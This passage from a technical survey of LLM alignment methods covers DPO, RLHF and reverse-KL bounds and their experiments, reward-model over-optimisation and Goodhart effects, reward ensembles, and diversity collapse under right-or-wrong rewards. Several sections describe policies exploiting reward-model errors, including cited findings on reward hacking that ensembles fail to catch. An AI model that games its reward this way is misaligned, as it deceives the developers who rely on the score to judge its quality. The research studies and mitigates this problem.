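reverse KL: ln|Π| / n + C_R ln|R| / (γ² n).

In the direct fit, poor coverage multiplies the difficulty of choosing a language model. In the reverse-KL method, it multiplies only the difficulty of choosing a reward model, because the policy step uses only the dataset's prompts and generates its own responses. For example, if γ = 1, both coverage coefficients are 20, ln|Π| = 1,000 and ln|R| = 100, the bounds are 20,000/n for the direct fit and 3,000/n for reverse KL. If there were as many reward models as language models, the second bound would be 21,000/n and reverse KL would lose its advantage. The result therefore depends on much the same assumption that Swamy and colleagues make, that the checker is easier to learn.

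A reward model does not by itself improve the bound. Preference distillation has the same bound as the direct fit if it uses the dataset's own response pairs, and a better one only if the pairs come from a model that covers good responses well. These bounds, including the one for reverse KL, are upper limits on the error, so a larger bound for DPO does not prove that it performs worse. They also assume perfect optimisation, and the factor 1/γ² is 10,000 at γ = 0.01, the value used in the paper's summarisation tests of the direct fit and reverse KL.

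### What the experiments support

*Beyond RLHF* compares each new objective with an existing method on summaries of Reddit posts. It compares preference distillation with REBEL, which fits differences in reward by minimizing squared error. The table shows the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, with standard deviations over three training runs. It also shows the larger model's divergence from its reference model.

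| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | KL from π_ref, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 ± 1.0 | 55.6 ± 0.5 | 54 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 24 |
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 30 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 29 |
| RLHF | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 24 |
| Reverse KL | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 24 |

The gap of 26 points between DPO and RLHF on the larger model is far too large to be chance. The 2-point gain from the entropy term could be chance, since each figure comes from 600 test posts and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The other gains over existing methods range from 1.0 to 3.4 points and are also close to the sampling error. Preference maximum likelihood stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO, as one would expect from a penalty based on fresh samples.

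The large gap also overstates the benefit of a reward model. The four methods that use a reward model were trained for about two and a half days on four GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO and six for preference maximum likelihood. They also sampled their test summaries at a temperature of 0.7, while the two direct methods used 0.1. Swamy and colleagues found a benefit of 10 to 12 points with matched updates, which is a better estimate.

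On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward-model methods had no consistent lead. The table gives percentages.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 53.2 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 52.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 54.5 | 41.9 |

On Arena Hard, both direct methods beat both reward-model methods. The paper does not report how much these scores vary between runs, and its chat tests did not include RLHF or reverse KL. In the 2025 version, *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues wrote that their framework consistently matched or outperformed RLHF and DPO. The later abstract makes the more modest claim that the methods are competitive.

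Win rates also cannot be used to test the paper's central claim that the corrected objective recovers π*. A model can win more comparisons by concentrating on its best answers, which moves it away from π* if π* is more varied. So far, evidence that the entropy term brings the model closer to π* comes from the small simulation, where π* is known.

### When fresh samples help

On-policy data does not help every model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models for two rounds with DPO. Each round used either a fixed set of responses from other models or samples from the model being trained. The preference model PairRM labelled both. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

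| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 gained more from on-policy data at every stage and reached a 44.5% win rate after two on-policy rounds. Zephyr did better with fixed data in the first round, but on-policy data then gave it a much larger gain in the second. Phi-2 did slightly better with fixed data throughout, although its changes were small and its win rates very low.

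Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer in general, and later needs high-quality responses near its own best output. This fits Zephyr well, because a weak model's samples may all be poor, and choosing between them then teaches it little about good answers.

These experiments are consistent with the argument that on-policy samples add no information. PairRM acted as the source of true preferences, so its labels on new samples were new evidence, whereas Swamy and colleagues' reward model had learned only from the original comparisons. A developer therefore gains information by paying people to judge the current model's responses, but scoring those responses with an existing reward model only makes better use of old information.

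### Choosing a method

When responses are long and the set of comparisons is fixed, a separate reward model applied to fresh samples is usually the better choice if the developer has enough computing power. PPO is not essential, since Swamy and colleagues obtained their gain with the DPO loss and a single batch of samples. Before starting, the developer should check the reward model on held-out comparisons, including paraphrases and responses from the language model it will train. If it ranks these no better than DPO's implicit reward does, there is little reason to expect a gain from the extra stage.

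Offline DPO is a sensible choice when responses are very short, when computing time is scarce or when the only available reward model is weak. It is also a good first round before on-policy training when the language model's own samples are poor. If there is money for more human judgements after that, the current model's responses are the most useful ones to judge.

The entropy term is worth adding when the developer wants the model to reproduce a range of preferences. To see whether it works, the developer should compare the model's mix of responses with the intended mix, because win rate could rise either when the model matches that mix more closely or when it gives a narrower set of answers.

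## When the reward model is wrong

A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons contains errors, and training the policy against it can magnify them. Early in policy training, the reward model's scores and the true quality of the responses usually rise together. Later the scores keep rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

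### One overrated response

Suppose the toy case has a fourth response, D, which the reference model gives once in 10,000 samples. Its true reward is −2, but the reward model scores it at 3, above A's 1.79. All other scores are correct. The table shows the exact KL-penalised optimum.

| β | Share of D | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
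| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 2.99 | −1.96 |

Lowering β to 0.5 helps because it moves probability from C to A. Lowering it further concentrates probability on D. Every row shows the optimal policy for its β, so better training would not prevent the decline. In the reward-maximisation view, the policy now favours the response for which the reward model's error is largest.

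In the density-estimation view, the estimate of p* is already wrong before the policy step. The theorem assumes that every pair can appear in the comparisons. If D never appears, the network's score for D is a guess, and tilting multiplies D's odds by e^(error/β) relative to what the correct score would give. An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the true reward lost in this way. If π* is the optimum for the true reward, one can write their result as

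loss = −Cov(true reward, e^(error/β)) / E[e^(error/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over responses from π*. They describe the loss as growing exponentially with error/β. This is true of the weight on an overrated response, but the loss itself cannot exceed the range of true rewards. The formula also shows which errors matter. Errors unrelated to quality cause no loss at a given β. Quality suffers when the reward model overrates bad responses more than good ones.

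A developer can estimate the effect before training by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring each one with both the reward model and a more trusted judge, and reweighting the samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the reward gain, though small values of β needed more. But a thousand samples would probably not include D, so this check can miss the rare errors that do the most damage.

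### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a GPT-3 model against each one, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

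They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses costs 5.9 nats. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods, and a larger b means over-optimisation begins sooner. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Its formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

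Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, whereas four times as much new data improved the results substantially. This suggests that the limit was information about preferences, not training time. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

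Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random noise alone does not explain the decline. If the learned score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, choosing responses by score raises the true reward half as much as the score, so the true reward keeps rising.

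Gao and colleagues also tested KL penalties of different strengths. At a given distance from the starting model, a penalty raised the learned score but did not measurably increase true reward. It only made training settle closer to the starting model, much like stopping early. The distribution-matching view explains this result. The reward-tilted distribution has the highest learned reward possible at its distance, but it is not guaranteed to have the highest true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also has its own limits on how fast the policy changes.

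A KL divergence that is a safe limit for one method may also be wrong for another. PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. In tests on summaries and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n came close to the highest possible learned reward at each divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

### Over-optimisation without a search for reward

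Offline DPO over-optimises even though it never samples from the model during training and so cannot search for responses that a reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss ignores a pair once the preferred response leads by a set margin. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, win rates often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model was affected most, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

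The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n. The fit therefore does not show that the same mechanism is responsible. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer cannot use them to decide when to stop training. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

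Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the same gaps in the data that allow likelihood displacement. In a small artificial task with one comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data. This supports the density-estimation account of how over-optimisation can begin, but it does not establish that unseen responses caused the decline in summary quality.

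### When a small divergence gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can protect against a reward error that is occasionally enormous. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies that combine arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

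The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high threshold t, raising the probability of a score above t to c/t, and otherwise leaving the relative probabilities unchanged. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of responses now score above t. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses rose.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^(−3), and take c = 10 and t = 10,000. The new policy gives such a response once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10^12. Its average reward rises by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. With t at one million, the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the chance had been e^(−t), the same gain would have required a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. Since at least 99.9% of the responses are ordinary, true utility need not improve at all.

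In the Bayesian account, such a reward has no posterior, because the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

Real systems don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because a limit on length makes the number of possible responses finite and so there is a highest score. The theorem therefore matters only if some scores are extraordinarily large. It also proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models. Scores for ordinary chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed, though the results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous on one model. They also searched directly for strings with high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. They found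 no sign of a heavy tail, though their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

The same paper also proves that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of true utility V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. The reason is easiest to see when both tails fall faster than any exponential. The tilt e^(U/β) then splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), and the second factor does not affect the distribution of V.

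The weak assumption is that the reward model's error is independent of true utility. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The reward model is then right on average at every level of utility. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so as we select for ever higher scores, average utility approaches only 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which would illustrate the same problem. They suspect that a similar dependence between error and utility explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Such dependence is also the more immediate problem, since it can cause harm without extreme scores.

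Limiting rewards to a fixed range rules out heavy tails but not over-optimisation. With rewards between 0 and 1, tilting at β = 0.1 can multiply the odds of one response over another by e^10, or about 22,000. A limit can also hide real differences, as in a trading system, where the largest gains and losses matter most.

### An accurate reward model in the wrong place

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the reward model's average error under the trained policy π by the product of its root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied its training data and a coverage coefficient. If the prompts are the same and the training comparisons came from the reference model π_ref, the coefficient is the square root of the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses.

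The toy case shows how large the coefficient can be. The root-mean-square error over the reference model's responses is only 0.05, because the reference model rarely produces D. But at β = 0.1 the coefficient is 99, so the bound is 4.94. The actual average error under the policy is also 4.94, because the policy has moved almost entirely to D, the one response the reward model gets wrong.

Tang and colleagues also study a common way to stabilise training, clipping log(π/π_ref) to between −τ and τ. Clipping reduces noise but changes the objective, and no amount of data removes that bias. It also caps the penalty on any response at βτ. With β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the cap is 0.5, so a policy can gain from any larger error in the reward, however far it has moved from π_ref.

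One proposed rule sets τ so that the share of responses clipped shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, it clips the most extreme 4.4%. The rule minimises a bound on the error in the developer's measurement of the objective, but it may not be the best choice for limiting over-optimisation.

### How far to optimise

Early stopping makes sense under either account, but the developer needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model, such as new human judgements of the current model's responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, try to calculate a suitable distance from the amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain from M comparisons is roughly

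s √(2 × the smaller of KL and log M),

where s is the standard deviation of true rewards. They leave out of this simple form an adjustment for how many responses are relevant to each prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies only another 0.7 nats. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the maximum gain by just 40%.

The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Neural networks do generalise, but the predicted trend still held when a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is uncertain. A line in M explained only 57%.

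Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train any policies. Their largest best-of-n test, with 8,192 responses, reached a KL divergence of 8 nats, while log M for their largest dataset is 12.6. PPO also needs more KL for the same improvement, so log M is a guide to how the KL limit should grow with M, not a value for the limit.

### Comparisons from the current model

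The density-estimation view suggests collecting comparisons on responses the current policy is likely to produce. Gao and colleagues predicted that training in k rounds, with a new reward model each round, would add b d log k to the true reward. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same between rounds and that the distances from each round can be summed.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small Pythia models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the annotator. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After one round, true reward collapsed at divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round no longer collapsed, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered as well as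 their number. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, but gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

Restarting from the original model also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. A better reward model cannot easily repair a policy that has already lost most of its variety.

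Fresh samples also need to be compared with different responses. At β = 0.1 in the toy case, 98% of pairs drawn from the current policy would compare D with itself, which gives no information about D's score. If one response came from the current policy and the other from the reference model, nearly every pair would compare D with something else. Since A beats D 98% of the time, a few such comparisons would be enough to detect the error.

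### Several reward models

Reward ensembles need no new judgements. The developer trains several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the data do not determine the score. If three models score D at 3, 1 and −1, their mean is 1, which is below A's score. A more cautious rule would use the lowest score, −1.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two cautious rules for combining the scores of several reward models: taking the lowest score, or lowering the score when the models disagree. With best-of-n, neither rule led to over-optimisation. With PPO, both reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A KL penalty can therefore be useful alongside an ensemble, even though it brought no benefit on its own in Gao and colleagues' tests.

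Ensembles cannot correct errors that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found several kinds of reward hacking that survived for this reason. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the members' average reward, which still contains any bias they share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing resources needed by giving one network three output layers. This did about as well as three separate models, although members that share a network may also share more errors.

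Disagreement can also help a developer decide which comparisons to send to annotators. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset. On new comparisons, the ensemble agreed with a simulated annotator 92% of the time where its members disagreed least and 59% where they disagreed most. Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to create comparisons that cause high disagreement. One writes a response that should leave little room for disagreement, and the other writes an alternative that provokes as much disagreement as possible.

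After training, the share of generated comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong prediction rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. However, about half of the ensemble's errors on the trained models' comparisons did not show high disagreement. The untrained models produced fewer high-disagreement comparisons, but by the same figures the ensemble got about 44% of those wrong, compared with 30% after training. When labels cost more than generating text, it may therefore be better to generate many responses with the untrained models and label only the pairs with the most disagreement. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether labelling the comparisons they found makes a reward model more robust.

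## Loss of diversity with right-or-wrong rewards

When a task has answers that are clearly right or wrong, a program that checks them can replace the reward model. It may compare a final number with a known solution, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Developers then use the same algorithms and KL-penalised objective as in preference training, although some set β to zero. The reward no longer depends on anyone's taste and contains few of the errors that lead to over-optimisation, but models trained this way still often produce less varied responses.

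### First-try accuracy and success over many tries

Researchers measure the loss of diversity with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In one GRPO run in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the general pattern on two Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where training improved accuracy on a single try but not success over many tries. The models were small and the training runs fairly short, so the results don't set a limit on what longer training can achieve.

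Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. Suppose a model solves each problem in half of a set 30% of the time and each problem in the other half 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first half and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The untrained model has the higher pass@k whenever k is 8 or more.

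### The shape of the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the fault lies in the objective. They ask what a model would look like if training reached the exact optimum, the reward-tilted distribution. The constant Z cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

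The log-odds of two responses are therefore their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β.

If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, their relative probability depends only on the reward term, which a small β magnifies, as it does with divided preferences. With β = 0.001, which developers do use, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

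If two responses have the same reward, as two correct answers do, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model for any β. Weakening the penalty therefore cannot make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely after training at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

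Whether such an optimum counts as collapsed depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response possible under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum. This is true, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the original toy case with β = 0.1, response C is still possible, but nobody would ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a distribution is diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

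### Raising the reward of rare correct answers

The log-odds formula also shows how to change the target. Suppose the developer wants every response with a reward of at least τ to be equally likely. One picks a good response z as an anchor and chooses a new reward r′ for each of the others so that its weight in the reward-tilted distribution equals that of z:

π_ref(y) e^(r′(y)/β) = π_ref(z) e^(r(z)/β).

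Taking logarithms and solving for the new reward gives

r′(y) = r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call this method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the anchor is the good response with the highest probability under the reference model, so rarer good responses get larger bonuses.

Suppose a checker accepts A and B in the toy case and rejects C. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum is 40% A and 60% B, and C has a probability of about one in 22,000. MARA uses B as the anchor and raises A's reward from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × ln 1.5, or about 1.04. A and B then each have half the probability.

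In their first test with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded any properly formatted answer. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still got the format right.

In a chat experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained against a learned reward model and tested on creative questions. A second reward model scored the answers, and a diversity measure counted how many of ten answers to a question were meaningfully different. RLOO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the two MARA versions differ in the direction of the KL penalty.

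| Training | Score from second reward model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so the forward-KL version's gain in variety is suggestive, while the other version's is too small to distinguish from chance. The untrained model still had the most diverse answers by a measure based on their meaning. On a drug-design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for an established method, but MARA's molecules fell into slightly fewer structurally different groups.

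Like the entropy bonus in preference matching, MARA works on individual strings of text instead of ideas, so an idea that can be worded in more ways gets more probability. Its bonus also favours long answers, because each extra token lowers a response's probability under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a correct answer whose log probability is 100 lower than the anchor's gets a reward of 11 instead of 1.

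### The reference model restricted to correct answers

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that all correct answers earn the same maximum reward. Without a penalty, any model that never makes a mistake therefore earns the full reward of 1, however varied its answers are.

A small penalty breaks the tie. Among all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model is the reference model restricted to correct answers. It gives wrong answers zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged, like the dialogue model in the earlier example that never swears. To see why it is closest, let S be the share of the reference model's responses that are correct. For any distribution q over correct answers,

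KL(q || π_ref) = KL(q || restricted model) + log(1/S).

The last term is the same for every q, so the total is lowest when q is the restricted model.

The KL-penalised optimum approaches this distribution as β falls to zero. At any positive β, the correct answers already have the right proportions, and the optimum's share of correct answers is

S e^(1/β) / (1 − S + S e^(1/β)).

This formula lets a developer calculate the β needed for a desired success rate. A 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and about 0.46 if it is right half of the time. The same β gives very different success rates on different problems. At β = 0.23, the optimum raises a success rate of 10% to 90%, but raises a rate of 1% only to about 45%.

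In theory, a weak penalty should produce a model that is always right and as varied as before, but Dymetman argues that the result can change completely if the network cannot represent this target. In his example, the reference model gives five answers probabilities of (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and the first three answers are correct. The table compares four possible policies. The last two columns give their scores, which are the share of correct answers minus β times the divergence.

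| Policy | Probabilities | Correct | KL from π_ref | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted reference model | (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Always the first answer | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Varied, with some errors | (0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04) | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly the third answer | (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

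The restricted model has the highest score at both values of β. If the network can't represent it, the best remaining policy at β = 0.1 is the varied one, which is almost the same as the restricted model except for its 7% error rate. At β = 0.01 the varied policy scores lowest, below a policy that always gives the first answer, because a few percentage points of accuracy outweigh almost any loss of variety when β is small.

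This matters because a model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single correct answer. Reproducing the restricted model is harder, because the right probability for each early token depends on how likely every continuation is to end in a correct answer. Theoretical work that Dymetman cites shows that for some simple checkers, no model of the usual kind can reproduce the restricted model exactly.

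He demonstrated the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The reference model's sequences were correct 35% of the time. The trained model chose its last token based only on the middle one, with no access to the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone.

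Limited capacity explains only part of this collapse. The same small model could have kept all three copied sequences in their original proportions without making any mistakes, and it would have scored higher because it would have diverged less from the reference model. The final drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman also reports that a model with enough capacity to represent the target still collapsed at small β, and that starting it from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse.

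### Matching the restricted model with another divergence

If the restricted model is the right target, a developer could try to train towards it directly. Reverse KL won't work, because it is infinite for any model that has any chance of giving a wrong answer. Forward KL is finite, and earlier work on generation with distributional control had used it for requirements such as including a certain word. In a simple version, the developer trains on the reference model's correct answers with supervised learning, without reinforcement learning.

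Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences with a setting α, which runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Their program scores each response by

(target(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

with a maximum of 10 to keep training stable. The target probability of a correct answer is its probability under the reference model divided by S, which the program estimates from samples. A wrong answer has a target probability of zero and so always scores −1. With α = 0, a correct answer that the model gives five times too rarely scores 4, and one that it gives five times too often scores −0.8. With α = 0.999, both score almost exactly 0, so the method treats all correct answers alike, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

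They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and held back 200 for testing. GRPO without a KL penalty greatly improved success on the first try, but by 16 tries the starting model had overtaken it. With α = 0.25, the new method had the highest pass@256 and still improved considerably on the starting model's pass@1. With α close to 1, it matched the reinforcement learning methods on the first try and usually lost less coverage than they did.

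Training for variety produced a smaller gain than GRPO on problems that the model could already sometimes solve. GRPO made many of these easy, but made others unsolvable within 256 tries. With α = 0.25, only three became unsolvable, and fewer became easy. GRPO with a strong KL penalty, β = 0.1, had a similar effect. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a penalty with β = 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 as no penalty, but a much lower pass@128. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, though the experiments also used different models and tasks.

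Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence causes the loss of variety, and that the target is sound. Their evidence comes from one starting model and one kind of task. They say they can't yet tell whether the divergence matters because it changes the best policy the network can represent or because it changes the course of training. They propose raising α gradually during training to find out.

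*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker's reward but replaces the reverse-KL penalty with forward KL or the related Jensen-Shannon divergence, using samples from the initial model to help the new model retain its earlier answers. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. The method differs from minimising forward KL to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Any extra variety among correct answers must therefore come from approximating those proportions better. A forward-KL penalty plausibly helps because it grows without limit as the probability of any of the initial model's answers approaches zero.

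### How repeated updates reduce variety

In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examine random noise in training as a possible cause of the loss of diversity. They show that an ideal update would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, leaving their proportions unchanged. Real updates, however, use a limited sample of responses, and each new sample comes from the model produced by the previous update.

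Suppose a model gives two equally good answers with probability 50% each, and an update based on a few samples is equally likely to move it to 60–40 or 40–60. The average is still 50–50, so the update has no bias, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The next update starts from the new split, and nothing pulls the model back toward 50–50. This resembles genetic drift, in which a population loses gene variants by chance even when none has an advantage.

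Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way when every response has the same reward, if entropy is concave along each possible update. Individual updates can still raise it. They tested the explanation by giving every response a reward of −1. The theory predicts that entropy will still fall on average, through rare but sharp drops, even though common responses are the most likely to be sampled and pushed down, which might seem to increase variety. The experiment showed such drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a noise-reducing baseline also slowed the loss of entropy, while the final training reward stayed about the same.

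Noise is not the only way that training can favour one correct answer over another. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that works without it. They consider a model with one adjustable score for each answer and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. If a(y) is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the current average, the log-odds of two answers change at the rate

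π(A) a(A) − π(B) a(B).

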